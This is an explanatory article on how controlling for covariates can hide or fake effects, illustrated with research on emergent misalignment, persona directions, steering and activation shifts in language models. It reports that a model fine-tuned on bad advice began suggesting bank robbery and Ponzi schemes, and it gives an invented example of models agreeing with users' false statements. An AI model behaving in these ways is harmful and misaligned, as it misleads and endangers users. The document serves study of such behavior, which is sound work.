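# When controlling for a covariate erases a real effect in studies of AI model behavior

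## Covariates, partial correlation and causal graphs

A covariate is any additional variable that a researcher includes in an analysis of how one factor (the treatment, X) affects another (the outcome, Y). Controlling for a covariate, or adjusting for it, means comparing cases that have the same value of it. For example, a doctor studying whether coffee harms the heart might compare smokers who drink coffee with smokers who don't, because smokers may both drink more coffee and have worse hearts regardless of coffee. Regression, partial correlation, matching and filtering the data are all ways to make this kind of comparison.

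Researchers use the same tools to study language models. They find that a training choice or a quantity inside the network is correlated with a behavior, then add a covariate and see the correlation shrink or vanish. They usually conclude that the correlation was spurious, and sometimes they are right. But the same result can also occur when the training choice or internal quantity does change the behavior and adjusting for the covariate hides the effect.

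### A persona direction as the covariate

The running example comes from work on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to misbehave on one narrow topic may start to misbehave on many others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little longer on a small set of examples, which changes its weights (the stored numbers that determine its output) so that it becomes more likely to give answers like those in the examples. They used 6,000 questions with deliberately wrong answers in each field, such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on the bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

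Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model in which each list has 5,120 entries and is therefore a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, and the position of the activations along it is a single number. Some directions are associated with recognizable traits. Wang and colleagues found one along which activations are highest for quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona".

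Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of a direction in the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Both Wang and colleagues and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) report that steering along persona directions raised or lowered misalignment, which is a good reason to suspect that such directions play a causal role.

Suppose an analyst has 40 fine-tuned copies of one model, half trained on harmful advice and half on sound advice. For each copy, the analyst records X (1 for harmful advice, 0 for sound), M (how far the activations have moved along the persona direction) and Y (the share of answers that a grader marks as misaligned). X and Y correlate strongly. When the analyst controls for M, the effect of X disappears. Among copies with the same persona shift, those trained on harmful advice are no more misaligned than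 the others.

Readers could conclude from this result either that harmful advice was never the problem or that it causes harm through the persona shift. A developer who draws the first conclusion will train on the data.

### What counts as a case

The analyst computes the correlation across whole models, but the cases could also be checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), prompts, single sampled answers, or components of the network such as layers or features. This choice determines which questions the data can answer. Within one fine-tuned model, every answer comes from the same training data, so X never varies and cannot correlate with anything. M and Y still vary from answer to answer, but a correlation between them describes differences among prompts and samples, not the effect of the training.

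The choice also determines how much evidence there is. If each of the 40 models answers 44 prompts ten times, the table has 17,600 rows, but they come from only 40 training runs. Nadaf draws 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and counts each question as one case instead of fifty. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so treating them as independent would overstate the sample size.

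### Partial correlation

The partial correlation of X and Y given a covariate Z is the correlation that remains once the part of each that Z predicts linearly has been taken out. One way to get it is to regress X on Z, regress Y on Z, and correlate the two sets of leftovers. With a single covariate there is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations:

r_xy.z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

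The numerator of the partial correlation subtracts from the observed correlation the amount that X and Y would share if Z were their only link. Suppose the analyst's table, with M in place of Z, gives r_xy = 0.72, r_xz = 0.90 and r_yz = 0.80 (invented numbers). The product of the last two is 0.72, so the numerator and the partial correlation are both zero.

Most analysts report a regression coefficient instead. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, set out how the two relate. If all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and Z is

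b = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / (1 − r_xz²)

The coefficient and the partial correlation have the same numerator and differ only in scaling, so they always have the same sign and reach zero together. When they are not zero, their sizes can differ noticeably. With r_xy raised to 0.80 in the invented table, the partial correlation is about 0.31 and the coefficient is 0.42.

Two cautions apply before any causal question comes up. First, with r_xz = 0.90, the covariate accounts for 81 percent of the variance in X, so the adjusted estimate rests on the remaining 19 percent, spread over 40 models. A coefficient near zero then has a wide margin of error, which could easily include a moderate effect. Second, the method removes only linear dependence. When the variables are jointly normal, the setting Waldorp and Marsman work in, a partial correlation of zero means that X and Y are independent given Z. This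 does not hold in general, and a yes-or-no treatment and a percentage outcome are not jointly normal.

Neither formula specifies which variable causes which. Waldorp and Marsman give an example in which two variables have a correlation of one third but a partial correlation of zero given a third variable, which they describe as an alternative explanation of the correlation. That description is fair if the third variable is a common cause of the other two. But the same numbers fit equally well if the third variable lies on the path from one to the other, in which case it is the mechanism of the effect rather than an alternative explanation. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood wrote in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) that mediation and confounding are "identical statistically and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds".

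### Seeing a variable and setting it

Researchers draw causal graphs to state the conceptual grounds. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, suggest thinking of the model behind such a graph as a short computer program that generates each variable in turn from its causes and random noise. Anyone who has the program can rewrite one line and run it again, which is impossible with the data alone.

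Their example is an imaginary population in which half the people exercise, and those who do are never overweight and never get heart disease. Among the rest, each condition affects one person in three, independently of the other, so one sixth of the population has heart disease. No overweight people exercise, so their rate of heart disease is one third, twice the average. If we rewrite the program so that everybody is overweight, half of them still exercise and the line for heart disease is unchanged, so the rate remains one sixth.

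In this example, observing that someone is overweight is informative about their heart, but making them overweight does not affect it. Hardt and Recht write the second operation as do(W := 1), using the "do-operator", which deletes every arrow that points into W on the graph. The two operations agree in a second version of the example, where body weight influences exercise instead of the other way round, and both give one sixth.

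Cho (2024) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that Bayes' rule lets us reverse the arrow between two variables without changing their joint distribution, so no number of observations of the pair alone can establish its direction. Experiments on language models have an advantage here because researchers can manipulate so much of the model. They can observe M by recording the position of activations along the persona direction, or change M by steering the model. Similarly, researchers set X when they assign the training data, but only observe it when they download models that other people have fine-tuned. In that case, the apparent effects of X may partly reflect whatever led those people to choose their data.

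The main roles a third variable M can play are confounder, mediator and collider. A confounder is a common cause of X and Y. M would be one if the analyst had measured it on downloaded models before fine-tuning and the people who picked harmful data were those whose models were already toxic. A mediator is a variable that X changes and that in turn changes Y. M is one if bad advice shifts the persona and the shifted persona produces the bad answers. A collider is a common effect of X and Y. M would be one if the analyst measured it while the model was writing, so that both the training and the misaligned words already written pushed the activations along the direction.

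According to Hardt and Recht, controlling for a confounder removes the distortion it causes, controlling for a mediator removes part of the real effect, and controlling for a collider creates an association.

### Four datasets with the same slope

Statistics are little help in telling these roles apart, as D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) show with a teaching exercise in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*. They wrote four short programs of the kind described above and simulated 100 data points from each. In every dataset, a regression of Y on X alone gives a slope of 1, and X has a correlation of 0.7 with the covariate Z. The scatterplots of Y against X also look alike.

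| Role of Z | How the program generates the data | Slope without Z | Slope adjusted for Z | True effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | Y = X + noise; Z = 0.45X + 0.77Y + noise | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | X = Z + noise; Y = 0.5X + Z + noise | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | Z = X + noise; Y = Z + noise | 1 | 0.00 | 1 in total, 0 apart from Z |
| M-bias | Z = 8U₁ + U₂ + noise; X = U₁ + noise; Y = X + U₂ + noise | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

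The collider and confounder rows are the most uncomfortable pair. Adjustment roughly halves the slope in both, and Z correlates with Y at about 0.8 in both. Yet the adjusted figure is right for the confounder and wrong for the collider. (The 0.55 is partly luck of the draw. The equations for the collider imply about 0.41 in a very large sample, which would be further from the truth.)

The mediator row is a simplified version of the analyst's persona table. X affects Y only through Z, so holding Z fixed reduces the slope from 1 to 0. Which slope is right depends on the question. The unadjusted slope measures how much Y changes when X changes, while the adjusted slope measures any effect X has on Y other than through Z.

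M-bias is named for the shape of its causal graph, in which a covariate Z has two unmeasured causes, U₁ and U₂. U₁ also affects X and U₂ also affects Y, but Z affects neither X nor Y. Suppose Z is a toxicity score that a developer records before fine-tuning. The developer's carelessness (U₁) might raise the score and worsen the fine-tuning data, while the text from the model's original training (U₂) might raise the score and worsen later answers. In this setup, controlling for the score lowers the estimated slope from the correct value of 1 to 0.88, even though the score seems an obvious covariate to include.

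In epidemiology, many analysts treat a covariate as a confounder, and keep it in the model, if including it changes the estimate by more than ten percent. The chapter *Causal inference is not (just) a statistical problem* in the online book *Causal Inference in R* uses the same four datasets to show that this rule also cannot distinguish between them. The estimates change by 45, 50, 100 and 12 percent, so the rule would keep Z every time. Choosing correctly requires knowing how the data were generated, and no statistic computed from X, Y and Z can substitute for that knowledge.

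Some of the causal information needed is easy to obtain, such as whether a covariate was measured before the treatment. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues also simulated data with an earlier and a later measurement of each variable. When they adjusted only for the pre-treatment value of Z, the slopes were 1.00 for the collider, 0.50 for the confounder and 1.00 for the mediator, all correct for the total effect. M-bias still gave 0.88, because in that structure Z can precede both X and Y and adjusting for it still biases the estimate. However, they cite several statisticians who consider the pure form of M-bias very rare in practice.

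In the persona table, the analyst measured the shift M after fine-tuning, so M cannot have caused the choice of training data. But if the models came from other people's projects and started out different, M may partly reflect an earlier trait that did cause that choice.

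## Confounders: when adjustment removes a false effect

In the persona table, a confounder would be something that affects both the choice of training data and the misaligned answers, such as the toxicity of downloaded starting models. An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of the data should control for it.

This definition depends on the arrows in a causal graph, not on whether the estimate moves when the analyst adds the covariate. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) points out that some estimates, such as the odds ratio, move even in a randomized trial. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, reports effects as ratios of odds. Suppose harmful training raises the share of misaligned answers from 20 to 50 percent on mild prompts and from 50 to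 80 percent on provocative ones. The odds ratio is 4 for each kind of prompt. With equal numbers of both, the overall share rises from 35 to 65 percent, which is an odds ratio of 3.45. Adding the kind of prompt to the analysis therefore raises the estimate by 16 percent, even though the kind of prompt cannot be a confounder, because every model answered the same prompts. This shift can also cancel the change due to a true confounder, which then looks harmless.

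*On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six definitions from the literature against two requirements: controlling for all the confounders should remove all the confounding, and each confounder should help remove it in at least some analysis. The only definition that meets both counts a pre-treatment covariate as a confounder if it belongs to some set that removes the confounding, no smaller subset of which would. This is slightly broader than "common cause" because it also includes variables that lie between a common cause and the treatment or the outcome.

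### The back-door criterion

A path between X and Y is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. X affects Y through paths on which every arrow points from X toward Y. A back-door path begins with an arrow pointing into X, as in X ← Z → Y, and can make X and Y correlate even if X has no effect on Y. Controlling for Z blocks this path. In X → Z ← Y, Z is a collider, which blocks the path unless the analyst controls for Z or for anything Z affects.

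Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, turned these rules into a test for choosing covariates, the back-door criterion. A set of covariates Z passes if X does not affect any member of Z, directly or through other variables, and if Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y. In symbols:

Z ∩ De(X) = ∅ and (X ⊥ Y | Z) in G*

Here De(X) is the set of variables that X affects, ⊥ means that Z blocks all paths between the two variables, and G* is the graph after we delete every arrow that leaves X, so that only the back-door paths remain. If Z passes, the adjustment formula gives the effect of setting X to the value x:

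P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

To adjust for Z, we group the cases by their value of Z, find the outcome's rate among cases with X = x in each group, and average these rates, weighting each group by its share of all cases.

The smallest graph with a confounder has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The joint distribution of the three variables is a product with one factor for each line of the program that generates the data:

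P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

Setting X by hand overwrites the line for X, so the factor P(x | z) drops out. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), uses this step for graphs of any size. The other two lines still run as before, which leaves P(z) P(y | x, z), and summing over z gives the adjustment formula. If we merely observe X, the corresponding sum is

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

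The two expressions differ only in their weights. The observed rate weights each group by its share of the cases with X = x, and confounding arises because those shares differ between treated and untreated cases.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 downloaded models were built on a toxic starting model and 100 on a clean one. Developers used harmful data to train 80 of the toxic starts and 20 of the clean ones. The harmful data have no effect, so models give misaligned answers 30 percent of the time after a toxic start and 10 percent after a clean one, whichever data they were trained on. Models trained on harmful data then average 26 percent and the others 14 percent, a false gap of 12 points. The adjustment formula weights toxic and clean starts equally, which gives 20 percent for either kind of data and no gap. If harmful data instead added 10 points to the rate of every model trained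 on them, the raw gap would be 22 points and the adjusted gap 10.

The formula needs cases with harmful data and cases with sound data in every group. If every developer with a toxic start had chosen harmful data, we would have no rate to enter for sound data after a toxic start. Hernán and Robins call this requirement positivity in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). When positivity fails, a regression still produces a number, but only by extrapolating from the groups that have both kinds of data.

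### Covariates that the treatment cannot change

The first half of the criterion is easiest to check when the covariate is part of a model's architecture or chosen by the researcher. Layer depth is an example, because nothing a layer computes can change its position in the network.

Steering works at some layers of a model and fails at others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether a score that takes little compute can predict which. To calculate the score, Billa applied the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer and counted how often the top-ranked token was already the correct answer. He did this at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for five families of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography. He then steered toward a chosen answer at each layer and measured how much more probable that answer became. Across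 the 130 combinations of layer and prompt family, the score and the steering effect had a rank correlation of +0.777.

The score and the steering effect both increase with depth, so depth alone could make them correlate. The assumed graph has arrows from depth to both. The partial correlation given the layer number is +0.507, so the association remains after adjusting for depth.

It is less clear how much of the correlation depth explains. The first figure is a rank correlation and the second an ordinary correlation, so the drop between them is hard to interpret. Within individual families, the correlation rose from 0.814 to 0.869 for sequences such as days of the week and fell from 0.758 to 0.372 for geography, where it was no longer statistically significant. Neighboring layers also resemble each other, so the 130 points are less independent than they were taken to be in calculating the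 reported p-value, which is below one in a billion. The score is zero up to layer 15 and climbs steeply from about layer 18, so a method that removes only a straight-line trend will leave some of depth's influence in the data.

Billa ran two further checks. In the first, he shuffled the steering effects among the layers within each family 10,000 times, and no shuffle matched the original correlation. This rules out chance but not depth as the explanation, because shuffling also destroys the link between steering effect and depth. The second check, which is more useful, looked only at combinations with a score above zero. Among these, the score still correlated with the steering effect, but the layer number did not separate effective layers from ineffective ones.

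In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) gave each layer its own indicator variable, which removes a depth trend of any shape, not only a linear one. They tested six models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Each dataset contains pairs of desired and undesired answers. They built a steering direction from half of the pairs and measured its effect on the other half. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of answer divided by the spread within each kind. It correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall, and at 0.74 after they controlled for either layer or dataset.

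Another predictor was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the pairs differ. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.16 and 0.39 in the individual models, but the pooled correlation was only 0.07 after controlling for layer. Since steerability cannot change a layer's position, it is sensible to conclude, as Bhattarai and Alhanai do, that this measure was mostly tracking depth.

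The surviving correlations still do not establish effects, because nobody in these studies directly changed the signal-to-noise ratio or the readability score. Bhattarai and Alhanai say that an unknown third variable could drive both their predictors and steerability. Such a variable would not matter to an engineer who only needs a prediction to choose a layer.

Confounders can hide an association as well as create one. When Billa compared concept families that differed in prompt format, number of possible answers and size, the correlation between steerability and his score was +0.18 and not significant. He then built families with two possible answers each, about 22 items per answer and consistent templates. Across 24 of these families, the correlation was between +0.86 and +0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them,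 it is only about +0.5 on Gemma-2-2B.

Prompt format matters in a different way when researchers compare a model before and after alignment training. They normally give the base model plain text but put the aligned model's input in a chat template, which adds fixed markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, recorded both models' activations on 200 harmful requests, subtracted one set from the other, and counted how many directions it takes to capture 95 percent of the variation in the difference. Putting the base model's prompts in the same template reduced the count from about 46 to 12 for Llama-3.1-8B (a factor of 3.9), from 34 to 17 for Gemma-2-9B (2.0) and from 34 to 16 for Qwen-2.5-7B (2.2). A lower count means that the difference spreads over fewer directions, not necessarily that it is smaller.

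On the graph, the researcher's choice of setup determines both the weights (base or aligned) and the template, and the template affects the activations. The template is therefore not a common cause, but it lies on a back-door path that runs through one. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) counts such variables as good controls. The template's role here is hard to dispute, because training the weights does not add a template to the prompt. But no statistical adjustment could have fixed the original comparison, because every aligned run had the template and no base run did, which is a complete failure of positivity. Nakamura therefore had to run the base model again.

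Matching the template did not fully solve the problem. Other researchers have found a "refusal direction", the difference between an aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The main direction of Nakamura's matched shift had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with it (1 would mean the same direction). When he also subtracted the average shift on 200 harmless prompts, the similarity rose to between 0.50 and 0.86. Some of that rise comes from the subtraction itself, which introduces the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests that defines the refusal direction.

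The topic of a conversation is a harder case. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) asked whether a few parts of a network are responsible for toxic replies. A unit that responds to politics could look responsible only because political prompts more often get toxic replies. They had two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, complete prompts from a standard toxicity dataset. GPT-4 labeled 7.5 percent of Bloomz's replies and 5.2 percent of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. They estimated how much of the prompts' effect on toxicity passes through each MLP (a block of units, roughly one per layer), with and without weighting the data to balance the topics.

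With the weights, the contributions were more even across the blocks, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localized. Fotouhi and colleagues show this as flatter curves. They call the experiments preliminary and leave testing the effect of switching off the identified units to future work.

Fotouhi and colleagues draw arrows from topic to the prompt and from topic to the toxicity of the reply. The main reason to accept topic as a confounder is that a user chooses it before the model computes anything. But the model receives only the prompt, so topic can influence the reply only through the prompt's text. A separate arrow from topic to toxicity makes sense if "prompt" means the 25-number summary they analyzed, which omits part of the text. They also measured topic by sorting the same prompts into three clusters, which makes the measured topic a function of the treatment. The clusters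 are coarse, with toxicity rates in Bloomz of 8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 percent, so adjusting for them may remove only part of topic's influence. It is reasonable to suspect topic as a confounder in studies of this kind, but this experiment is weak evidence about how much it matters.

### Correlation with both variables is not enough

Analysts commonly follow the rule of controlling for whatever correlates with both X and Y. The four simulated datasets from the previous section are a good test of this rule. The table gives the correlations implied by their equations in a very large sample. It also includes a stricter version of the rule, traditional in epidemiology, which requires the covariate to correlate with the outcome among cases with the same treatment.

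| Role of Z | Correlation with X | Correlation with Y | Partial correlation with Y given X | Control for Z to get the total effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Collider | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.61 | No |
| Mediator | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.71 | No |
| M-bias | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.12 | No |

Z satisfies both versions of the rule in every case, but controlling for it is right in only one. The mediator has the strongest association with the outcome, so an analyst who ranked candidate covariates by these numbers would choose it first. The shift M in the persona table also satisfies the rule easily, whatever its role.

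Restricting the rule to pre-treatment covariates does not prevent M-bias, in which controlling for Z opens a back-door path that was previously closed. VanderWeele and Shpitser show that the traditional definition of a confounder fails for this reason, because a variable can meet it without helping to reduce bias in any analysis.

The rule can also miss covariates that the analyst needs. Pearl's 2009 survey includes a graph in which every set of covariates that removes the confounding contains one particular variable. That variable can still be uncorrelated with both the treatment and the outcome when associations along different paths cancel.

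### Randomizing the treatment

If a coin flip decides who receives the treatment X, the coin is the only cause of X. No other cause of Y has an arrow into X, so there are no back-door paths, even through variables that nobody has measured or thought of, and nothing to adjust for.

Hernán and Robins explain the same point by imagining that the assistants in a randomized trial mix up the two groups and treat the wrong one. The expected result does not change, because both groups would have responded to the treatment in the same way, a property Hernán and Robins call exchangeability. Randomization makes groups exchangeable in expectation, but in a small experiment they can still differ by chance. Controlling for a pre-treatment covariate that predicts the outcome can then make the estimate more precise, but it isn't needed to remove bias.

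Some experiments give different cases different odds of treatment, and these need adjustment. In Hernán and Robins's invented trial of heart transplants, 7 of 13 treated patients and 3 of 7 untreated patients die, so the death rate is 1.26 times as high with a transplant. But the investigators gave transplants to 75 percent of patients in critical condition and only 50 percent of the rest. With or without a transplant, two thirds of the critical patients and a quarter of the others die. The transplant has no effect on the death rate, and controlling for the patients' condition shows this.

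Copies of a single model are identical before fine-tuning, so they cannot start with different prognoses as patients in a medical trial can. The random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, varies from run to run, as do the sampled answers. A confounder can enter only if something else differs systematically between the groups, such as the learning rate or the number of training steps. Researchers can prevent this by using the same settings and the same list of seeds for both kinds of data.

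The base model is usually not chosen at random. If all the copies share it, it cannot confound the comparison, but the result may not hold for other models. If a study includes several base models, which differ in size, capability and earlier training, the researcher can assign some copies of each to one kind of data and the rest to the other, then compare copies of the same base model.

The datasets are not chosen at random, and adding more runs does not fix that. Suppose all 20 copies in the harmful group train on one file of bad advice and the other 20 on one file of sound advice. The experiment then gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of using the first file instead of the second. But the files may also differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of harmfulness. Hernán and Robins describe a similar problem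 with "the effect of weight loss", which depends on whether people lose the weight by dieting or by exercise. Writing right and wrong answers to the same questions removes some of the differences, and using several independently written files of each kind lets researchers check whether the result depends on a particular file.

Researchers can often randomize such incidental features directly. Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice prompts and randomly assigned the letters A and B to the desired and undesired answers. Otherwise, their steering directions might have represented a preference for one letter.

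Randomly assigning the training data does not randomize the persona shift M. M still comes after X and may be an effect of it. If it is, controlling for M violates the first condition of the back-door criterion, even in a randomized experiment.

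## Mediators: how adjustment erases a real effect

If training on harmful advice makes a model's answers worse by shifting its persona, the shift M is a mediator. If the entire effect occurs through M, an analyst who compares only models with the same M will find no difference between those trained on harmful advice and those trained on sound advice, however large the effect is.

Epidemiologists call this mistake overadjustment. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, found that researchers used the word loosely, sometimes just to mean that a model had too many covariates. They define overadjustment bias as bias from controlling for a variable on a causal path from treatment to outcome, or for a proxy that such a variable affects. Unlike imprecision, this bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

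Schisterman and colleagues give an example using about ten million American births from 1999 to 2001. Babies whose mothers reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely as other babies to die within 28 days. When the researchers compared babies of similar birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03. They assume a causal graph in which smoking impairs the baby's development, which both lowers birth weight and raises the risk of death. Controlling for birth weight therefore removes some of the harm of smoking from the estimate. The estimate changes by 18 percent, so someone following the ten percent rule for spotting confounders would use the lower figure.

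Researchers who randomize the treatment make the same mistake. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, the researchers controlled for a variable that the treatment could have affected, dropped cases because of such a variable, or did both. In nine of these, the researchers' own analyses indicated that the treatment had changed the variable.

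In *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health*, Van Zwieten, Dai and colleagues (2024) examined 84 reviews. When assessing the risk of bias in studies, 54 percent of the reviews considered confounding, but only 2 percent considered overadjustment.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of X on Y is the change in Y that changing X causes through every pathway. When we hold a mediator fixed, we are instead studying a direct effect, the change in Y through pathways that bypass that mediator.

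Both questions can be worth asking. A developer deciding whether to train on a dataset needs the total effect, because users will get a model with whatever persona the data produced. An engineer monitoring the persona direction to catch damaged models needs the direct effect, because the monitor could miss any damage that bypasses the direction.

An effect is direct only relative to a particular mediator. Fine-tuning data can influence a model's later answers only by changing its weights, so if an analyst could control for the weights completely, any dataset would have zero direct effect, even one that ruined the model. The better an internal measurement captures what training did, the more of the training's effect disappears when the analyst controls for that measurement. It would be odd to count this as evidence that the training had no effect.

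### One set of correlations, two causal graphs

Suppose that the analyst's 40 models differ in the share of harmful examples in their training data, so that X is a continuous quantity, and that X, M and Y all have mean 0 and variance 1. If M is a mediator and there is no direct effect, the program that generates the data might be

M = 0.8X + noise
Y = 0.9M + noise

The correlation between X and M is then 0.8, and between M and Y it is 0.9. Because X is related to Y only through M, the correlation between X and Y is the product of these two, 0.72, and their partial correlation given M is exactly zero.

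Now suppose that M is a confounder and the training data have no effect at all:

X = 0.8M + noise
Y = 0.9M + noise

The correlation of X with Y is again the product of the other two.

| | M is a mediator | M is a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and M | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of M and Y | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of X and Y | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Partial correlation of X and Y given M | 0 | 0 |
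| Change in Y if a researcher raises X by 1 | 0.72 | 0 |

If the noise is normally distributed, the two programs produce the same joint distribution of X, M and Y, so collecting more data would not help distinguish them. In both cases the effect vanishes after controlling for the persona shift, but removing the harmful examples would improve the models only if M is a mediator.

Dynomight's blog post *Why "controlling for a variable" doesn't (usually) work* (2022) makes the same point about alcohol, food and weight. Eating more might make people both heavier and keener to drink, or drinking might make people eat more and so gain weight. In both cases, alcohol is associated with weight until we control for food. A randomized trial of drinking would show an effect on weight only in the second case.

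### A mediator measured with error

The discussion so far assumes that the analyst measures M perfectly. In practice, the measured persona shift depends on which prompts the analyst used, and the direction used to measure it is an estimate. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it is meant to measure, and the remaining variance is error.

Take the mediator program above and suppose that M has a reliability of 0.7. Random error multiplies each correlation with M by the square root of the reliability, so 0.8 becomes 0.67 and 0.9 becomes 0.75. The correlation of X and Y is still 0.72. The partial correlation is now

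(0.72 − 0.504) / √((1 − 0.448)(1 − 0.567)) ≈ 0.44

There is still no direct effect, but with 40 models, a partial correlation of 0.44 is statistically significant at the one percent level. The analyst would probably conclude that harmful data also do damage through something other than the persona. The regression coefficient of X would be 0.39, more than half of the total effect. Even at a reliability of 0.9, the partial correlation would be 0.21.

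Schisterman and colleagues derive a formula for a closely related case, in which the analyst controls for a measured consequence of an unmeasured mediator. If all the noise terms have variance 1 and there is no direct effect, the adjusted coefficient is

total effect / (1 + β²)

where β is the effect of the mediator on the measured proxy. Half of the total effect survives adjustment when β is 1, and a tenth survives when β is 3. Schisterman and colleagues therefore warn against splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts with the help of a proxy.

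It also matters whether the proxy is an effect of the mediator or a cause of it. Suppose researchers assign the training data at random and then control for each model's persona reading from before training. The earlier reading influences where the persona ends up, but holding it fixed doesn't stop the data from shifting the persona, so the estimate of the total effect is still correct.

Error in measuring a confounder causes a similar problem. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a partial correlation of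 0.33. This spurious result was statistically significant in 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

In the table above, a reliability of 0.7 would leave a partial correlation of 0.44 in both columns. That correlation would wrongly suggest a direct effect in the mediator case and that the training data matter in the confounder case.

Westfall and Yarkoni show that, other things equal, controlling for an imperfectly measured confounder produces more false positives as the sample grows, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect whatever the covariate failed to remove. With 30,000 cases, correlations of only 0.2 and a respectable reliability of 0.8, the false positive rate is 25 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. Studies of language models can easily reach this size when each case is a single prompt or answer.

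An analyst who knows the size of the error can correct for it. Dividing the two weakened correlations by the square root of 0.7 restores 0.8 and 0.9, and the partial correlation returns to zero. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build this kind of correction into the estimation. To estimate the reliability of a persona reading, the analyst could take it on two separate sets of prompts and check how well the results agree across models. This would reveal error from the choice of prompts, but not whether the direction misses part of the persona, since both readings would miss the same part.

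### Pathways that work against each other

Adjusting for a mediator can also make an effect appear. Consider an invented study of whether models trained with more computing power (X) are more likely to agree with users' false statements (Y). More computing power gives a model more factual knowledge (M), with a coefficient of 0.8, and knowledge makes it less likely to agree, with a coefficient of −0.5. But the extra training also makes the model better at guessing what users want to hear, which raises agreement by 0.4 without involving M. In a linear model without interactions, the total effect is the direct effect plus the product of the two coefficients along the mediated path:

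0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0

The raw correlation between computing power and agreement is zero. After the analyst controls for knowledge, the coefficient of computing power is 0.4 and the partial correlation is about 0.24. Statisticians call this pattern suppression. A traditional test for mediation requires computing power and agreement to correlate before the analysis continues, so an analyst who followed it would stop here and miss both pathways.

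The total effect of zero is the right figure for predicting whether the next, larger model will agree with more false statements on average. The direct effect helps predict where the direct and indirect effects might not cancel out. Larger models could be noticeably more agreeable on topics about which extra training adds little knowledge, such as a user's private life.

Schisterman and colleagues wrote that controlling for a mediator typically biases the estimate of the total effect toward zero, and later papers repeated this. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, argue that the bias can go in any direction. They simulated a population in which education makes women less likely to smoke, smoking causes breast cancer, and education raises the risk of breast cancer in other ways. The risk was 2 percentage points higher among women with more education, and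 controlling for smoking raised the difference to 13 points.

To predict the direction of the bias, Smit and colleagues compare the sign of the mediated effect with the sign of the rest of the effect. If the signs match, controlling for the mediator moves the estimate toward zero. If they differ, it exaggerates the estimate, or reverses its sign when the mediated effect is the stronger one. For example, with a direct effect of 0.2 and a mediated effect of −0.4, the total effect is −0.2 and the adjusted estimate is +0.2. This rule assumes that the treatment and the mediator do not interact, and it may not hold for odds ratios.

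### The same variable before and after training

In the persona table, M may be both a confounder and a mediator. Developers with toxic starting models might be more likely to choose harmful data, which might then make the models even more toxic. In dynomight's equivalent example, alcohol and food influence each other and both affect weight. The raw association between drinking and weight is then stronger than the true effect, while the association after controlling for food is weaker than the true effect.

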